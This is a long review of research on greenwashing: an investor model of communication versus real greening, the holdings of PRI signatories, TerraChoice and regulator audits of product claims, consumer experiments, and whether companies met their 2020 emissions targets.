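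A company that matches a rival's climate pledge and intends to fulfill it will look like a greenwasher until it has replaced equipment such as furnaces. Researchers who follow companies for only two or three years could mistake slow improvement for empty imitation. Only a longer record of emissions and spending would show the difference.

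## Investor pressure and the holdings of sustainable funds

Investors who prefer green companies make exaggeration profitable, but they can also punish it when it is discovered. Many investors also make green claims to attract clients, and researchers can check those claims against the shares the investors own. In the United States, institutions that publicly committed to responsible investment did not own better-rated companies than other institutions did.

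### A reward for high scores

Investors who like green companies accept lower returns on those companies' shares, so the companies can raise money more cheaply. Cartellier and colleagues cite estimates that capital costs the most polluting US companies about 1.5% to 2% more than the least polluting, although other research suggests the difference could be close to zero. Investors judge companies by scores from rating agencies, and a company can raise its score without cutting its pollution.

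Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib model this problem by giving each company a true environmental value and a public score. The company can invest in green projects ("greening"), which raises the true value, or communicate, which raises only the score. The score gradually returns to the true value through the agency's work and through scandals that reveal part of the gap. A company greenwashes if it communicates more than it greens when its score already matches or exceeds its true value.

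| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | How strongly investors prefer companies with high scores |
| δ | How heavily the company discounts future savings |
| R | How quickly the score returns to the true value |
| κᵥ, κ꜀ | Unit costs of greening and communication |
| α | How strongly investors penalise overrating that a scandal reveals |

Suppose first that investors impose no penalty (α = 0). One unit of communication raises the score immediately, but the effect fades at rate R, so its discounted value to the company is β/(δ + R). One unit of greening lasts forever and would be worth β/δ if the score reflected it at once. Because the score takes time to catch up, greening is worth β/δ − β/(δ + R), which is R/δ times as much as communication. The company therefore greenwashes if

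κᵥ/κ꜀ > R/δ.

For example, if δ is 0.1 and R is 0.5, a unit of greening is worth five times as much as a unit of communication. If greening costs ten times as much, the company communicates more than it greens, and its score settles above its true value. If greening costs only four times as much, the company doesn't greenwash. In the calibration in a July 2024 manuscript by Cartellier and colleagues, greenwashing stops when the cost ratio falls to 5.7. A company that heavily discounts the future also has less reason to wait for greening to show up in its score.

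This condition does not include the company's environmental record, so a clean company and a heavy polluter with the same costs, patience and risk of exposure would greenwash equally. Polluters would be more prone to greenwashing if going green cost them more, and less prone if scandals exposed them more often.

### What a penalty changes

The penalty makes communication less attractive because investors demand a higher return from companies that scandals have shown to be overrated. The next table continues the example in which greening costs ten times as much as communication. The inputs are invented, and the results follow from the formulas in the July 2024 manuscript. (The rating agency closes the gap at a rate of 0.3 a year. Scandals occur 0.4 times a year and reveal half the gap on average. Investors' memory of them fades at a rate of 0.1 a year. β and κ꜀ are both 1.)

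| Penalty (α) | Average communication | Average greening | Long-run overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The penalty sharply reduces overrating and slightly increases greening, but it never eliminates greenwashing, because α does not appear in the condition for greenwashing either. This is because the model assumes that the penalty grows with the square of the revealed gap, so a very small exaggeration brings almost no penalty. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, where the punishment is the same for any hidden failure, a large enough penalty does stop greenwashing. Which model is more realistic depends on whether investors punish small exaggerations.

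In the model, a scandal also leads a company to greenwash more afterwards, because it brings the company's score closer to the true value and so leaves less overrating to lose. Cartellier and colleagues see support for this in a 2023 study by Duchin, Gao and Xu, who found that companies sold polluting plants to firms under weaker environmental pressure and that total pollution did not fall.

With a penalty, companies can't simply replace greening with talk. Doubling the cost of greening in the last row of the table lowers average greening from 0.90 to 0.47. Communication also falls, from 1.03 to 0.67, because the company can't let its score get too far ahead of its true value. Overrating rises from 0.27 to 0.42. Cheaper green technology should therefore reduce exaggeration, whereas Boffa and colleagues' model of consumers predicts the opposite.

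The model also suggests that if investors already penalise overrating, exposing scandals more often and more thoroughly makes the penalty more effective, while better work by rating agencies adds little. In the model, companies do less greening and less greenwashing if investors care only how a company compares with the average.

Cartellier and colleagues describe a model by Chen in which greenwashing harms the reputation of all companies, so investors have less environmental influence as their green preferences grow stronger. In Cartellier and colleagues' own model, stronger green preferences give investors more influence, because they can single out the companies that scandals expose.

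### A partial test

Cartellier and colleagues tested part of their model on 3,769 companies from December 2015 to December 2022. They used monthly scores for environmental performance, reputation and controversies, which the data provider Covalence compiles from published news. They removed the effect of controversies from the reputation score and treated changes in the remainder as environmental communication.

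Average communication was positive in 98.8% of months. When a company's environmental score rose by one point, its communication fell by about 0.12 points, which is consistent with companies communicating less positively when they risk becoming overrated. The drop was larger among companies with high environmental scores (0.24 to 0.45 points, depending on the group) than among those with low scores (0.07 to 0.24).

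These results are weak evidence of greenwashing. The researchers had no adequate data on greening, so they could not distinguish a company that built a wind farm and described it accurately from one that publicized its environmental efforts but built nothing. They infer that many companies greenwash by also assuming that communication is much cheaper than greening. Both scores also come from one provider's reading of the news, and such scores tend to return toward their usual level after an unusual month, which could produce a similar pattern even if companies had no strategy.

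The test also leaves out the model's main predictions, about how companies respond to investors. Cartellier and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* in November 2025 with the same conclusions. A more direct test would follow companies whose green ownership suddenly rose, for instance because they joined a sustainability index, and compare their claims with their investments. Researchers could study the penalty using greenwashing accusations. Eckberg (2025), for example, collected 296 allegations against large European companies from 2018 to 2023 to measure share-price reactions.

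Some evidence suggests that investors can restrain companies by pressing them directly. In a 2023 study cited by Cartellier and colleagues, Bingler and three co-authors found that investors who engaged with companies through climate initiatives reduced those companies' "cheap talk" about the climate.

### Disclosures that don't affect the share price

A company with a poor record may care more about not alarming investors than about impressing them. It can satisfy demands for transparency by publishing a lot about environmental topics that have little effect on its finances. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* tests this idea on US companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq from 2003 to 2016, using Sustainability Accounting Standards Board standards to identify which topics are financially material (likely to affect profits or value) in each industry.

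Companies with poor environmental performance devoted a smaller share of their disclosures to material topics and a larger share to immaterial ones. They particularly favoured less prominent topics and general commitments not tied to specific results. A haulage company, for example, might write a lot about office recycling and little about fuel.

A company can do this without hiding bad news, by publishing both good and bad facts that give investors no financial reason to react. Readers may mistake the mixture for candour.

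Despite an apparent conflict, the finding is compatible with Marquis, Toffel and Zhou's result that more damaging firms publish figures on their largest impacts. Pollution can be environmentally important but financially immaterial, because it can do great harm without costing the polluter anything.

The hypotheses concern proportions, which makes the motive harder to identify. If a company publishes ten material items and ten immaterial ones, then adds ten more immaterial ones, the material share falls from a half to a third even though the company has withheld nothing new. It may have started answering more questionnaires.

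### Comparing investors' promises with their shares

An investor's claims are easier to check than a manufacturer's. A researcher who doubts a steelmaker's green advertising needs data on its furnaces. An institution that promises to invest responsibly has to keep that promise mainly through the shares it buys and how it uses them, and databases record many of those holdings.

The largest such promise is the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which big institutional investors launched in 2006 with support from the United Nations. Signatories commit to six principles, the first being to consider ESG issues when they analyse and choose investments. They pay an annual fee and publish a yearly report on what they have done. By the end of 2021 they managed more than $120 trillion, according to *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022).

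Gibson Brandon and colleagues compared 684 signatories with several thousand other institutions, using their shareholdings from 2003 to 2017. They standardised companies' ESG scores from three rating agencies and averaged them, then calculated a portfolio score for each institution by weighting each company's score by the value of the shares held. An institution with 60% of its money in a company that scores 1.0 and 40% in one that scores −0.5 would have a portfolio score of 0.4.

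The table gives the main estimates from a February 2022 working paper, adjusted for portfolio characteristics such as size and turnover. The unit is roughly one standard deviation of company scores. The last three rows cover 2013 to 2017, when signatories' own reports were available.

| Signatories compared with institutions that didn't sign | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | −0.05 (significant only at the 10% level) | +0.07 |
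| Change after signing, relative to similar institutions | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 |
| Say they apply ESG criteria to all their shares | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.09 |
| Say they apply them to some of their shares | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Apply them to none, or don't report | −0.12 | +0.06 (not significant) |

Signatories outside the United States had better portfolios than other institutions and improved them after signing. American signatories' portfolios were no better than those of other institutions and did not improve after signing, even when the signatories said they applied ESG criteria to every share they owned. The result does not depend on the giant index-fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and it also holds for American institutions' shares in US-listed companies alone.

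The differences are small, however. Gibson Brandon and colleagues say that signatories worldwide score about 120% higher than the average investor, but that percentage is large because the average is only 0.05 and the gain is 0.06. Most clients probably expect more than an improvement of 0.07 standard deviations when an institution promises to invest responsibly.

Gibson Brandon and colleagues cite other researchers who found similar problems in narrower groups. Kim and Yoon found that US mutual funds that signed the PRI did not have better ESG scores, and Liang, Sun and Teo found some greenwashing among the relatively few hedge funds that signed.

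### The worst signatories

The American signatories in the last row fit Delmas and Burbano's definition of a greenwasher unusually well. They made a public commitment but owned worse-rated companies than institutions that had made no such commitment, and the gap was largest on the environment (−0.13). This group accounts for about a quarter of the yearly observations of American signatories, compared with about an eighth for the equivalent group elsewhere.

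When these signatories were split in half by how well they had recently performed for their clients, only the poor performers had significantly worse portfolios than non-signatories. Separate splits showed the same pattern for those that served mainly retail clients, had more ESG incidents in their own operations, or joined in 2013 or later. Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest that such managers sign to win business, and that they face little scrutiny because ordinary savers are less able to monitor a fund manager than a pension fund's advisers are. But the whole group provides only 168 yearly observations, so each half is small, and the traits may overlap.

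These institutions didn't necessarily lie. Some told the PRI that they applied ESG criteria to none of their shares, and most answers to the PRI's questions are public. But a client who saw that an institution had signed the PRI and didn't read its answers could easily have been misled.

Clients don't seem to have distinguished between signatories with strong and weak ESG practices. American signatories attracted more money than similar institutions that hadn't signed, and the signatories with the weakest ESG practices attracted the most. Outside the United States, signing brought no extra money, and signatories that fully applied ESG criteria seemed to grow more slowly than non-signatories. Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest that responsible investment was already well established in Europe, so the label gave managers less of an advantage.

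This pattern supports the first half of Cartellier and colleagues' argument better than the second. Clients rewarded a green label but did not penalise managers whose public reports and holdings contradicted it. Scandals may influence clients more than reports do. Gourier and Mathurin found in 2024 that news of greenwashing led clients to withdraw money from funds marketed as sustainable.

### Ratings as a yardstick

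Gibson Brandon and colleagues judge portfolios by ESG ratings, which often differ between agencies. They average the ratings of three agencies, which reduces the effect of any one agency's errors, and the results were similar when they used each agency's ratings separately. But averaging can't remove a flaw that all three share. For example, if the agencies compare companies only with others in their industry, an institution can raise its score by buying shares in the best-rated oil companies.

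An institution can also keep its promise without raising its average rating. American signatories that said they applied ESG criteria to all their shares held about 2 percentage points less of their portfolios in alcohol, tobacco, gambling, oil and gas than non-signatories. A client who wanted to avoid those industries might care more about this difference than about the average rating.

Managers can apply ESG criteria through screening, which means including or excluding companies because of their ESG performance, or through integration, which means including ESG factors in the financial analysis. A manager who uses integration may still buy a badly rated company if the price is low enough. Outside the United States, only signatories that screened all their shares had better portfolio scores, and those that relied on integration did not. This difference can't fully explain the American result,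 because even American signatories that said they screened all their shares did not have better scores.

### Owning companies in order to change them

A fund could also hold a low-rated portfolio on purpose. An investor who buys shares in a polluter and persuades it to improve may do more good than one who buys shares in a company that is already clean. Selling a polluter's shares could even do harm. Cartellier and colleagues cite Hartzmark and Shue, who argue that a higher cost of capital can push polluting companies towards dirty projects that bring in cash quickly.

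This defence doesn't fit the worst American signatories well, because only 39% of them reported any engagement with companies on ESG issues, compared with 94% of American signatories that applied ESG criteria to all their shares. An institution that neither chooses companies by ESG criteria nor engages with them on these issues has little basis for calling itself a responsible investor.

For signatories that did engage, Gibson Brandon and colleagues checked portfolio scores over the next three years. The American ones still scored no better than non-signatories. This test could miss real success, because an investor who sells each company once it has improved and buys another low-rated one will always have a low-rated portfolio. The published version of the study addresses this problem more directly and reports that American signatories did not improve companies' ESG scores after investing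 in them.

Three years may be too short for an investor to change a company, and a rating may not reflect the change. Researchers could look instead at what signatories asked companies to do, how they voted, and whether the companies' measured emissions fell more than those of similar companies with other owners. They would also need more recent data, because the holdings data in this study end in 2017 and the PRI has since begun to remove signatories that don't meet its minimum requirements.

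## Consumer demand, product audits and experiments

Shoppers can make exaggeration profitable, just as green investors can. A misleading label is profitable if enough shoppers want greener products, choose one because of its label, and can't tell that the label is misleading. Audits suggest that questionable labels are common, and experiments show that people respond to green images and claims. There is much less evidence on whether firms exaggerate because of how shoppers respond.

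### Why audit results differ

The best-known audits are TerraChoice's *The Six Sins of Greenwashing* (2007) and its sequels, *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* (2009) and *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010). TerraChoice, a Canadian environmental marketing firm, sent researchers into large shops to record every product that made an environmental claim, then tested the claims against official guidance and its own view of good practice.

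Consumer regulators later ran their own checks, known as sweeps. ICPEN, an international network of these regulators, reported one in *Global sweep finds 40% of firms' green claims could be misleading*. The European Commission reported another in *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021), and its web page *Green claims* gives the results of a separate 2020 study. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, ran a sweep in 2022.

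| Audit | Sample | What counted against a claim | Share at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraChoice, 2007 | 1,018 products in six large North American shops | Any of six "sins" | All but one product |
| TerraChoice, 2009 | 2,219 products in 24 North American shops | Any of seven sins | Over 98% |
| TerraChoice, 2010 | 5,296 home and family products in 34 North American shops | Any of seven sins | Over 95% |
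| ICPEN sweep, 2020 | Almost 500 websites | Tactics that could mislead | 40% |
| EU sweep, published in 2021 | 344 online claims | Exaggerated, false or deceptive, in the authorities' view | 42% |
| European Commission study, 2020 | Green claims in the EU | Vague, misleading or unfounded | 53% |
| Australian sweep, 2022 | 247 businesses | Potentially misleading | 57% |

Some of the difference comes from what each auditor counted. A product fails TerraChoice's test if any one of its claims fails, and products in the 2010 audit made an average of 2.3 claims each. If 40% of claims were misleading, a product with two unrelated claims would have a 64% chance of failing. The unit counted isn't always clear. ICPEN reports that 40% of green claims could be misleading, whereas *40% of green claims made online could be misleading consumers* (Lawrence, 2021) reports misleading tactics on 40% of the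 sites.

The samples also differ. According to EUbusiness, European authorities screened a larger number of claims, then examined 344 that seemed dubious. The 42% is a share of those 344, so the share among all claims is probably lower. ICPEN says it selected its websites randomly. A 2007 press release published by interiors+sources also says that TerraChoice surveyed products randomly, but TerraChoice's researchers recorded every green claim they saw in shops the firm had chosen.

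Auditors also disagree about how to treat claims without evidence. In the EU sweep, traders gave no easily accessible evidence for 59% of the claims, according to Norway's consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, but the authorities judged only 42% to be exaggerated, false or deceptive. So the authorities did not condemn claims for missing evidence alone, whereas TerraChoice did.

Regulators said that the claims "could" mislead people or were "potentially" misleading, so none of these figures is a rate of proven deception. Later writers often drop the qualification. Calamai and colleagues, for example, write that 57% of the Australian businesses made misleading claims.

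### TerraChoice's seven sins

TerraChoice sorted the faults it found into six sins, then added a seventh in 2009.

| Sin | Example | Share of claims in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | Paper sold on its recycled content, with no mention of pollution from the mill | 57% |
| No proof | An "energy-efficient" lamp with no evidence or certification | 26% |
| Vagueness | "All natural" | 11% |
| Irrelevance | "CFC-free" shaving gel, decades after governments banned these chemicals | 4% |
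| Lesser of two evils | Organic cigarettes | 1% |
| Fibbing | A false claim to be Energy Star registered | Under 1% |
| Worshipping false labels | A company's own seal that looks like independent certification | Added in 2009 |

Only ten of the 1,018 products in the 2007 audit made a claim that TerraChoice considered simply false. Without hidden trade-offs and missing proof, its counts would leave about 300 failing products at most, or less than a third. (It seems to have filed each claim under one sin, so some of the unproven claims may also have been vague.)

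The hidden trade-off is selective disclosure on a product label. Suppose two paper towels have these invented figures, and each maker advertises only the recycled content.

| | Towel A | Towel B |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled fibre (on the label) | 100% | 40% |
| Emissions from producing the fibre | 100 g per roll | 250 g per roll |
| Emissions from the mill | 900 g per roll | 400 g per roll |
| Total emissions | 1,000 g per roll | 650 g per roll |

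A shopper who compares the labels will choose towel A, although towel B causes fewer emissions. Both labels are true, but both commit the sin because neither mentions the mill. A label fails TerraChoice's test if it ignores other important impacts, so even the greenest product on the shelf can fail.

The test also requires a judgement about which impacts matter. The share of products with a hidden trade-off fell from 71.3% in 2009 to 27.4% in 2010, and TerraChoice attributes at least part of the fall to a change in how it defined and applied this category. The overall failure rate hardly moved, partly because more products lacked proof. When nearly every product fails, researchers can't use an audit to tell which firms are more misleading than others.

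A newer British audit uses a similar standard. The consumer group Which? used a language model to screen about 20,000 product descriptions on 32 websites, then selected 1,000 products with green claims for closer study, according to the law firm Linklaters. One description of Adidas leggings advertised "85% recycled polyester" but didn't mention the release of microplastics or what happens to the leggings in landfill, according to a summary published by Mondaq.

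Which? did not establish whether the claims were true. Another Mondaq article adds that it may be unclear who wrote a description, because retailers sometimes edit the wording that brands supply. A misleading description may therefore come from the retailer or a brand's outdated text, rather than from a manufacturer's decision to deceive.

### Who did the counting

TerraChoice had a commercial interest in its results. The Trellis article *Is TerraChoice Greenwashing?* points out that the firm developed environmental standards and sold services for verifying claims. Manufacturers worried about greenwashing were potential customers. TerraChoice also advised shoppers in its reports to look for EcoLogo, a certification mark it promoted.

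The article objects that TerraChoice applied a word for deception to companies that had made valid claims but failed to document them. One example is Greenlist, SC Johnson's programme for reducing harmful ingredients in its products. Greenlist had won a presidential award for green chemistry, but its labels would probably fail TerraChoice's test because the company certified them itself. Outsiders could not check whether they had failed, because TerraChoice did not publish its verdicts on individual products. Its president, Scott McDougall, said that naming the products would encourage a witch hunt.

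The audits still have some value despite these criticisms, because two analysts assessed each product independently in 2010 and many of the faults they looked for can mislead shoppers. But the 95–99% failure rates are better evidence of poorly supported labels than of dishonest companies.

The audits also cannot show whether polluters mislead people more than clean firms do. *An Integrated Framework to Assess Greenwashing* describes a rival checklist from Greenpeace that includes "dirty company" among its criteria, while TerraChoice's list covers only the product and the claims made about it.

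One of TerraChoice's 2010 results conflicts with the usual picture of a greenwasher. Boutiques that presented themselves as selling only greener goods had the lowest share of products free of greenwashing "sins", at 0.5%, compared with 5.6% in big-box stores. Their products were also less likely to carry a recognised certification (12.8% against 22.8%). This may be because small suppliers care about the environment but lack the money to prove their claims. However, TerraChoice visited only five boutiques.

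### What shoppers reward

More than half of UK consumers say they take the environment into account when they shop, according to the Competition and Markets Authority, the CMA (2021). The head of the ACCC has said that consumers often pay higher prices because of green claims. Neither statement establishes how much a green claim is worth to a firm, because people may exaggerate their concern in a survey and a product with a green label may cost more because it uses better materials.

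An experiment can isolate the effect of a message by showing similar people different versions of the same advertisement. Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Russell (2015) did this with images of nature in *Can evoking nature in advertising mislead consumers?*. Dorfleitner and Utz (2023), in *Green, green, it's green they say*, cite that paper for the term "executional greenwashing", the use of colours or images, rather than words, to create a false impression of greenness.

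The images improved people's view of the brand's environmental record, especially among those who knew little about environmental issues. Adding a figure for environmental performance wasn't enough to correct the impression among these non-experts. When a traffic-light label accompanied the figure, the effect of the images disappeared among both experts and non-experts.

This experiment is good evidence that a firm can improve its image without making any factual claim, and that many people can't use technical data to correct the impression. It also suggests that publishing more figures, as many disclosure rules require, may do little for ordinary shoppers unless somebody interprets the figures for them. But the experiment measured what people thought of a brand, and a better image doesn't always lead to a sale.

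The reward also depends on how many rivals make the same claim. The CMA (2023) cites market research that found that up to 91% of dishwashing products and 100% of toilet products in the UK were marketed as green. A green claim can't set a product apart if all its rivals carry one, so an experiment that compares one green advertisement with one ordinary advertisement could overstate what a firm gains.

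### When shoppers learn about the firm's record

In another experiment, reported in *How Sustainability Ratings Might Deter 'Greenwashing'*, Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Larceneux (2011) showed people a company's messages about its social responsibility together with an independent rating. A poor rating made them think less of the brand, because they concluded that the company's motives were less sincere.

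In *Perceived Greenwashing*, Nyilasy, Gangadharbatla and Paladino (2014) told 302 participants that a company had either a good or a poor environmental record, and showed them a green advertisement, a general corporate advertisement or no advertisement. A poor record did more damage to people's attitudes to the brand when the company also ran a green advertisement. A heavy polluter with a well-known record would therefore do better not to run green advertisements.

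For companies with good records, both kinds of advertisement produced less favourable attitudes than no advertisement. The researchers explain this by the motives people attribute to a company that advertises. If consumers react this way outside the laboratory, clean firms have a reason to greenhush, as some owners of certified hotels in the Peak District seemed to do.

In both experiments, however, people learned about the company's record as part of the study. Shoppers rarely see an independent rating next to a product, and rating agencies often disagree. The results show how people might respond to a greenwasher once it is exposed, but a firm's incentive to greenwash also depends on how likely exposure is.

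Many experimenters also measure suspicion rather than deception. Dorfleitner and Utz describe a study of energy firms that asked participants, among other questions, whether a firm "pretends to be more environmentally friendly than it actually is". An honest firm could score worse on this question than a skilful greenwasher.

### Scepticism and honest firms

If shoppers stop believing green claims, exaggeration should become less profitable, but honest firms may suffer first. TerraChoice warned in 2007 that widespread greenwashing could cause this loss of trust and remove a financial reason to develop greener products.

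In an invented example, shoppers would pay £1 extra for a product they knew was greener. They can't check, so the extra they pay is proportional to the share of green claims they believe are true. A real improvement costs 50p per unit and a false claim costs 2p.

| Share of claims shoppers believe | Extra price they pay | Profit from a real improvement | Profit from a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
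| 80% | 80p | 30p | 78p |
| 30% | 30p | −20p | 28p |

When belief falls to 30%, the real improvement loses money but the false claim is still profitable. General scepticism reduces the reward for lying without making honesty more attractive. The example assumes nobody catches the false claim. If shoppers learn which firms lied, they can distrust those firms specifically, although in the spillover experiment described earlier, one brand's greenwashing also hurt other brands' green products.

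Dorfleitner and Utz cite Seele and Gatti, who argue that a false accusation of greenwashing harms a firm's legitimacy as much as a justified one. This makes broad audits risky. According to the Trellis article, TerraChoice's results could make shoppers more cynical and lead some companies to stop talking about real achievements.

A trustworthy eco-label would let honest firms escape this problem. In the example, if a certificate cost 10p per unit and convinced every shopper, the firm that made a real improvement would keep a profit of 40p. But a firm can imitate the certificate. TerraChoice bought a meaningless "certification" mark online for $15, and found false labels on about 31% of products in 2010, up from 23% in 2009. The European Commission counts 230 sustainability labels in the EU and says half of all green labels have weak or non-existent verification. Shoppers who can't remember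 which labels are reliable may discount all of them.

Among products certified by the programmes TerraChoice rated most highly, a little over 30% were free of greenwashing "sins", compared with 4.4% of all products. A product can carry an accurate certificate and still make vague or unsupported claims elsewhere on its packaging.

### How firms respond to demand

Repeated shop visits come closest to showing how firms respond to shoppers. In shops that TerraChoice visited for both its 2007 and 2009 reports, the number of products with green claims rose by 79% on average. In shops it visited in both 2009 and 2010, the number rose by 73% between the two years. TerraChoice attributes the growth to consumer demand, but it had no comparison group of products for which demand stayed the same.

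The share of products claiming to be free of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics, rose by 577% between the 2009 and 2010 audits. Two-thirds of the BPA-free and similar claims in 2010 were on toys and baby products, where parents would be most concerned. Of all toys and baby products with green claims, 89% lacked proof for at least one claim. Firms probably responded to parents' worries faster than they arranged independent tests. But many of the BPA claims may have been true, so the increase is evidence that demand leads firms to make more claims, but not that it leads them to exaggerate.

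TerraChoice also argues that firms improve with experience. In product categories with a longer history of green marketing, such as building materials and office products, 5.1% of products were free of sins, compared with 0.3% in newer categories such as toys and electronics. The older categories also had more certified products, and certification makes it easier to pass a test that penalises missing proof. Only 0.8% of tissue products were free of sins, although they have carried claims about recycled fibre for decades.

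A retailer could test the last link directly by introducing a verified traffic-light label for some product categories but not others. Researchers would track suppliers' claims as well as sales. If suppliers exaggerate because shoppers can't check, misleading claims should decline in the labelled categories. Researchers would also need to test the products to see whether suppliers had improved them or had only removed true claims along with false ones.

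## Corporate climate targets and whether they are met

Nobody can yet test whether a company will reach "net zero" emissions by 2050, so researchers have studied targets with earlier deadlines. Of the companies with targets due in 2020, most reported success, and nearly a third published no outcome that researchers could find. The few that reported failure faced no detectable penalty.

### Why a distant pledge is cheap

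A company reaches net zero when it emits no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the atmosphere or pays others to remove or avoid. If a company pledges to do so by 2050, outsiders can rarely prove that it doesn't intend to. Lyon and Maxwell assume in their model that investors can check what a firm publishes, but investors can't check whether a company has met a 2050 pledge until decades after it has benefited from the publicity.

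Most of the people who make climate pledges for 2050 will have left their companies by then. A chief executive who signed one in 2021 at the age of 55 will be 84. Successors will pay most of the cost, so the pledge suits the short-term thinking that Delmas and Burbano describe. The pledge is cheap even for a company that intends to keep it, because at a discount rate of 8%, spending $100 million in 25 years costs the equivalent of about $15 million today.

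Kacperczyk (2025), in *Decarbonization Commitments*, found that only 9% of the climate pledges companies reported to CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, run to 2050 or later, and almost half fall due in less than eight years. Such distant targets were more common in the news. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, collected 2,417 announcements from headlines between 2006 and 2023, and 26% named 2050 as the target year.

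### What a net-zero target can leave out

Companies divide their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is emissions from their own operations, and scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity and heat they buy. Scope 3 is other indirect emissions, including those from suppliers and from customers using the products. A company can set a net-zero target for scopes 1 and 2 alone, as the carmaker in this invented example does.

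| Emissions (million tonnes a year) | 2025 | 2050 | Does the target cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own factories and vehicles (scope 1) | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Purchased electricity and heat (scope 2) | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Suppliers (scope 3) | 15 | 18 | No |
| Customers driving its cars (scope 3) | 80 | 96 | No |
| Total | 100 | 115 | |
| Offsets the company buys | 0 | 1 | |
| Emissions under the target, minus offsets | 5 | 0 | |

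The carmaker meets its target and can truthfully say that its operations are net zero. But it sells 20% more cars, so total emissions from making and driving its cars rise by 15%. It could have met the target without cutting any emissions, by buying five million tonnes of offsets a year instead of one million.

An offset is a payment for somebody else to cut or remove emissions, such as by planting trees. Kacperczyk warns that pledges relying on offsets are at risk because a project may not deliver the reduction it claims, or the reduction may not last. A forest can burn down, for example. Net Zero Tracker, a group of research organisations, follows climate targets. According to *Intent to integrity* (2025), a summary of its latest yearly review, a third of companies plan to rely on nature-based removals, but only 4% have set a clear, separate target for removals. Without a separate target,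 readers can't tell how much a company plans to cut and how much it plans to offset.

Companies have a legitimate reason to be wary of scope 3 targets. NewClimate Institute's *Transition-specific alignment targets* points out that a company's scope 3 totals may not be comparable between years, because its business model and market share change. A company may therefore leave scope 3 out because the totals are unreliable, or because it wants to keep most of its emissions out of the target.

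### Targets that fell due in 2020

The most direct evidence on whether companies meet their targets comes from a 2025 study by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu in *Nature Climate Change*. They looked for the outcomes of targets with a 2020 deadline that 1,041 companies had reported to CDP. The counts below follow from their summary of the working paper, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*.

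| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target met | 633 | 61% |
| Target missed | 88 | 8% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

Among companies that reported an outcome, only 12% had missed their target. The 320 whose targets disappeared probably did much worse. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that researchers examined 117 of these companies that had promised to cut their total emissions and found that 63% would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies (28%) would have missed their targets in total.

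That still leaves more than a third of the 117 on course to succeed. Some may have met their target and kept quiet about it, as greenhushing firms do. Others may have replaced the target with a new one and stopped reporting on the old one. Finnair, for example, announced in 2017 that it would lower its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020 its financial statements didn't mention that target, but the airline had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

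The 61% success rate also calls for caution because companies reported their own outcomes and many had chosen modest targets. Lockdowns in 2020 probably made targets for total emissions easier to meet, but may have made some intensity targets harder, since a half-empty plane burns more fuel per passenger.

### What happened to companies that missed

Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the missed target, and only 16 of those did so in plain words such as "missing". They found no press releases about the failure from any of the 88 companies.

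The researchers searched two news databases and found coverage of only three of the failures, all of which the three companies had already admitted in their reports. They found no coverage of the targets that disappeared. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, this means the chance that the press would expose a hidden failure was close to zero.

Journalists gave met targets almost as little coverage as missed ones. The researchers found only 14 articles about the 633 companies that met their targets, and six of those were linked to the companies' own press releases. New targets received wide coverage, and ESG rating agencies viewed them favorably. A company could therefore gain publicity and a better rating by setting a target, and whether it met the target had little effect on either.

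Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, trading, shareholder proposals, the tone of news coverage or environmental ratings. The sample included only 88 failures, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected. Investors also can't react to failures that nobody reports, so these results don't show how they would respond to a well-publicised one.

### Which companies commit

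Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, compared companies with and without emissions targets in a sample of 17,385 from 2011 to 2019. Those with targets emitted more on average, but they were also larger. Among companies similar in size, industry and other traits, those with lower emissions were more likely to commit. Within the same company over time, a one-standard-deviation rise in direct emissions was associated with a 25% lower likelihood of a commitment reported to CDP.

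Jiang and colleagues found that companies with higher emissions were more likely to announce targets. Bolton and Kacperczyk found the same pattern until they compared companies within industries, so the two studies may conflict because they controlled for different things. Heavy industries may face more demands for a target, while the companies with the least to cut in each industry may be the first to respond.

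Many of the companies making pledges are cleaner than their competitors, even if the pledges are often empty. So the evidence doesn't fit the idea that pledges mainly serve to disguise the worst polluters. But heavy emitters that did commit planned slower cuts than cleaner companies did, and they were less likely to strengthen their targets later.

Companies may also have chosen flattering starting points. A company can count progress it made before the pledge by measuring its target from an earlier "base year". In 2015, for example, Pfizer adopted a target to cut emissions by 60% between 2000 and 2050, so any cuts in the first 15 years already counted. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that emissions were higher in the base year than in the two years on either side, especially among high emitters. They interpret this as strategic choice, since a high starting point makes any target easier to reach.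 However, a company that honestly used the year it started cutting emissions as its base would show a similar peak.

### What happens to emissions afterwards

Bolton and Kacperczyk found that in the year after committing to a target, companies cut their direct emissions more than similar companies that had made no commitment. After three years, there was little or no difference. Targets for emissions intensity (emissions relative to sales) had no detectable effect even on intensity, and they allow total emissions to rise as long as sales grow faster. Companies with later deadlines made smaller reductions, which gives some support to critics who regard distant pledges as empty.

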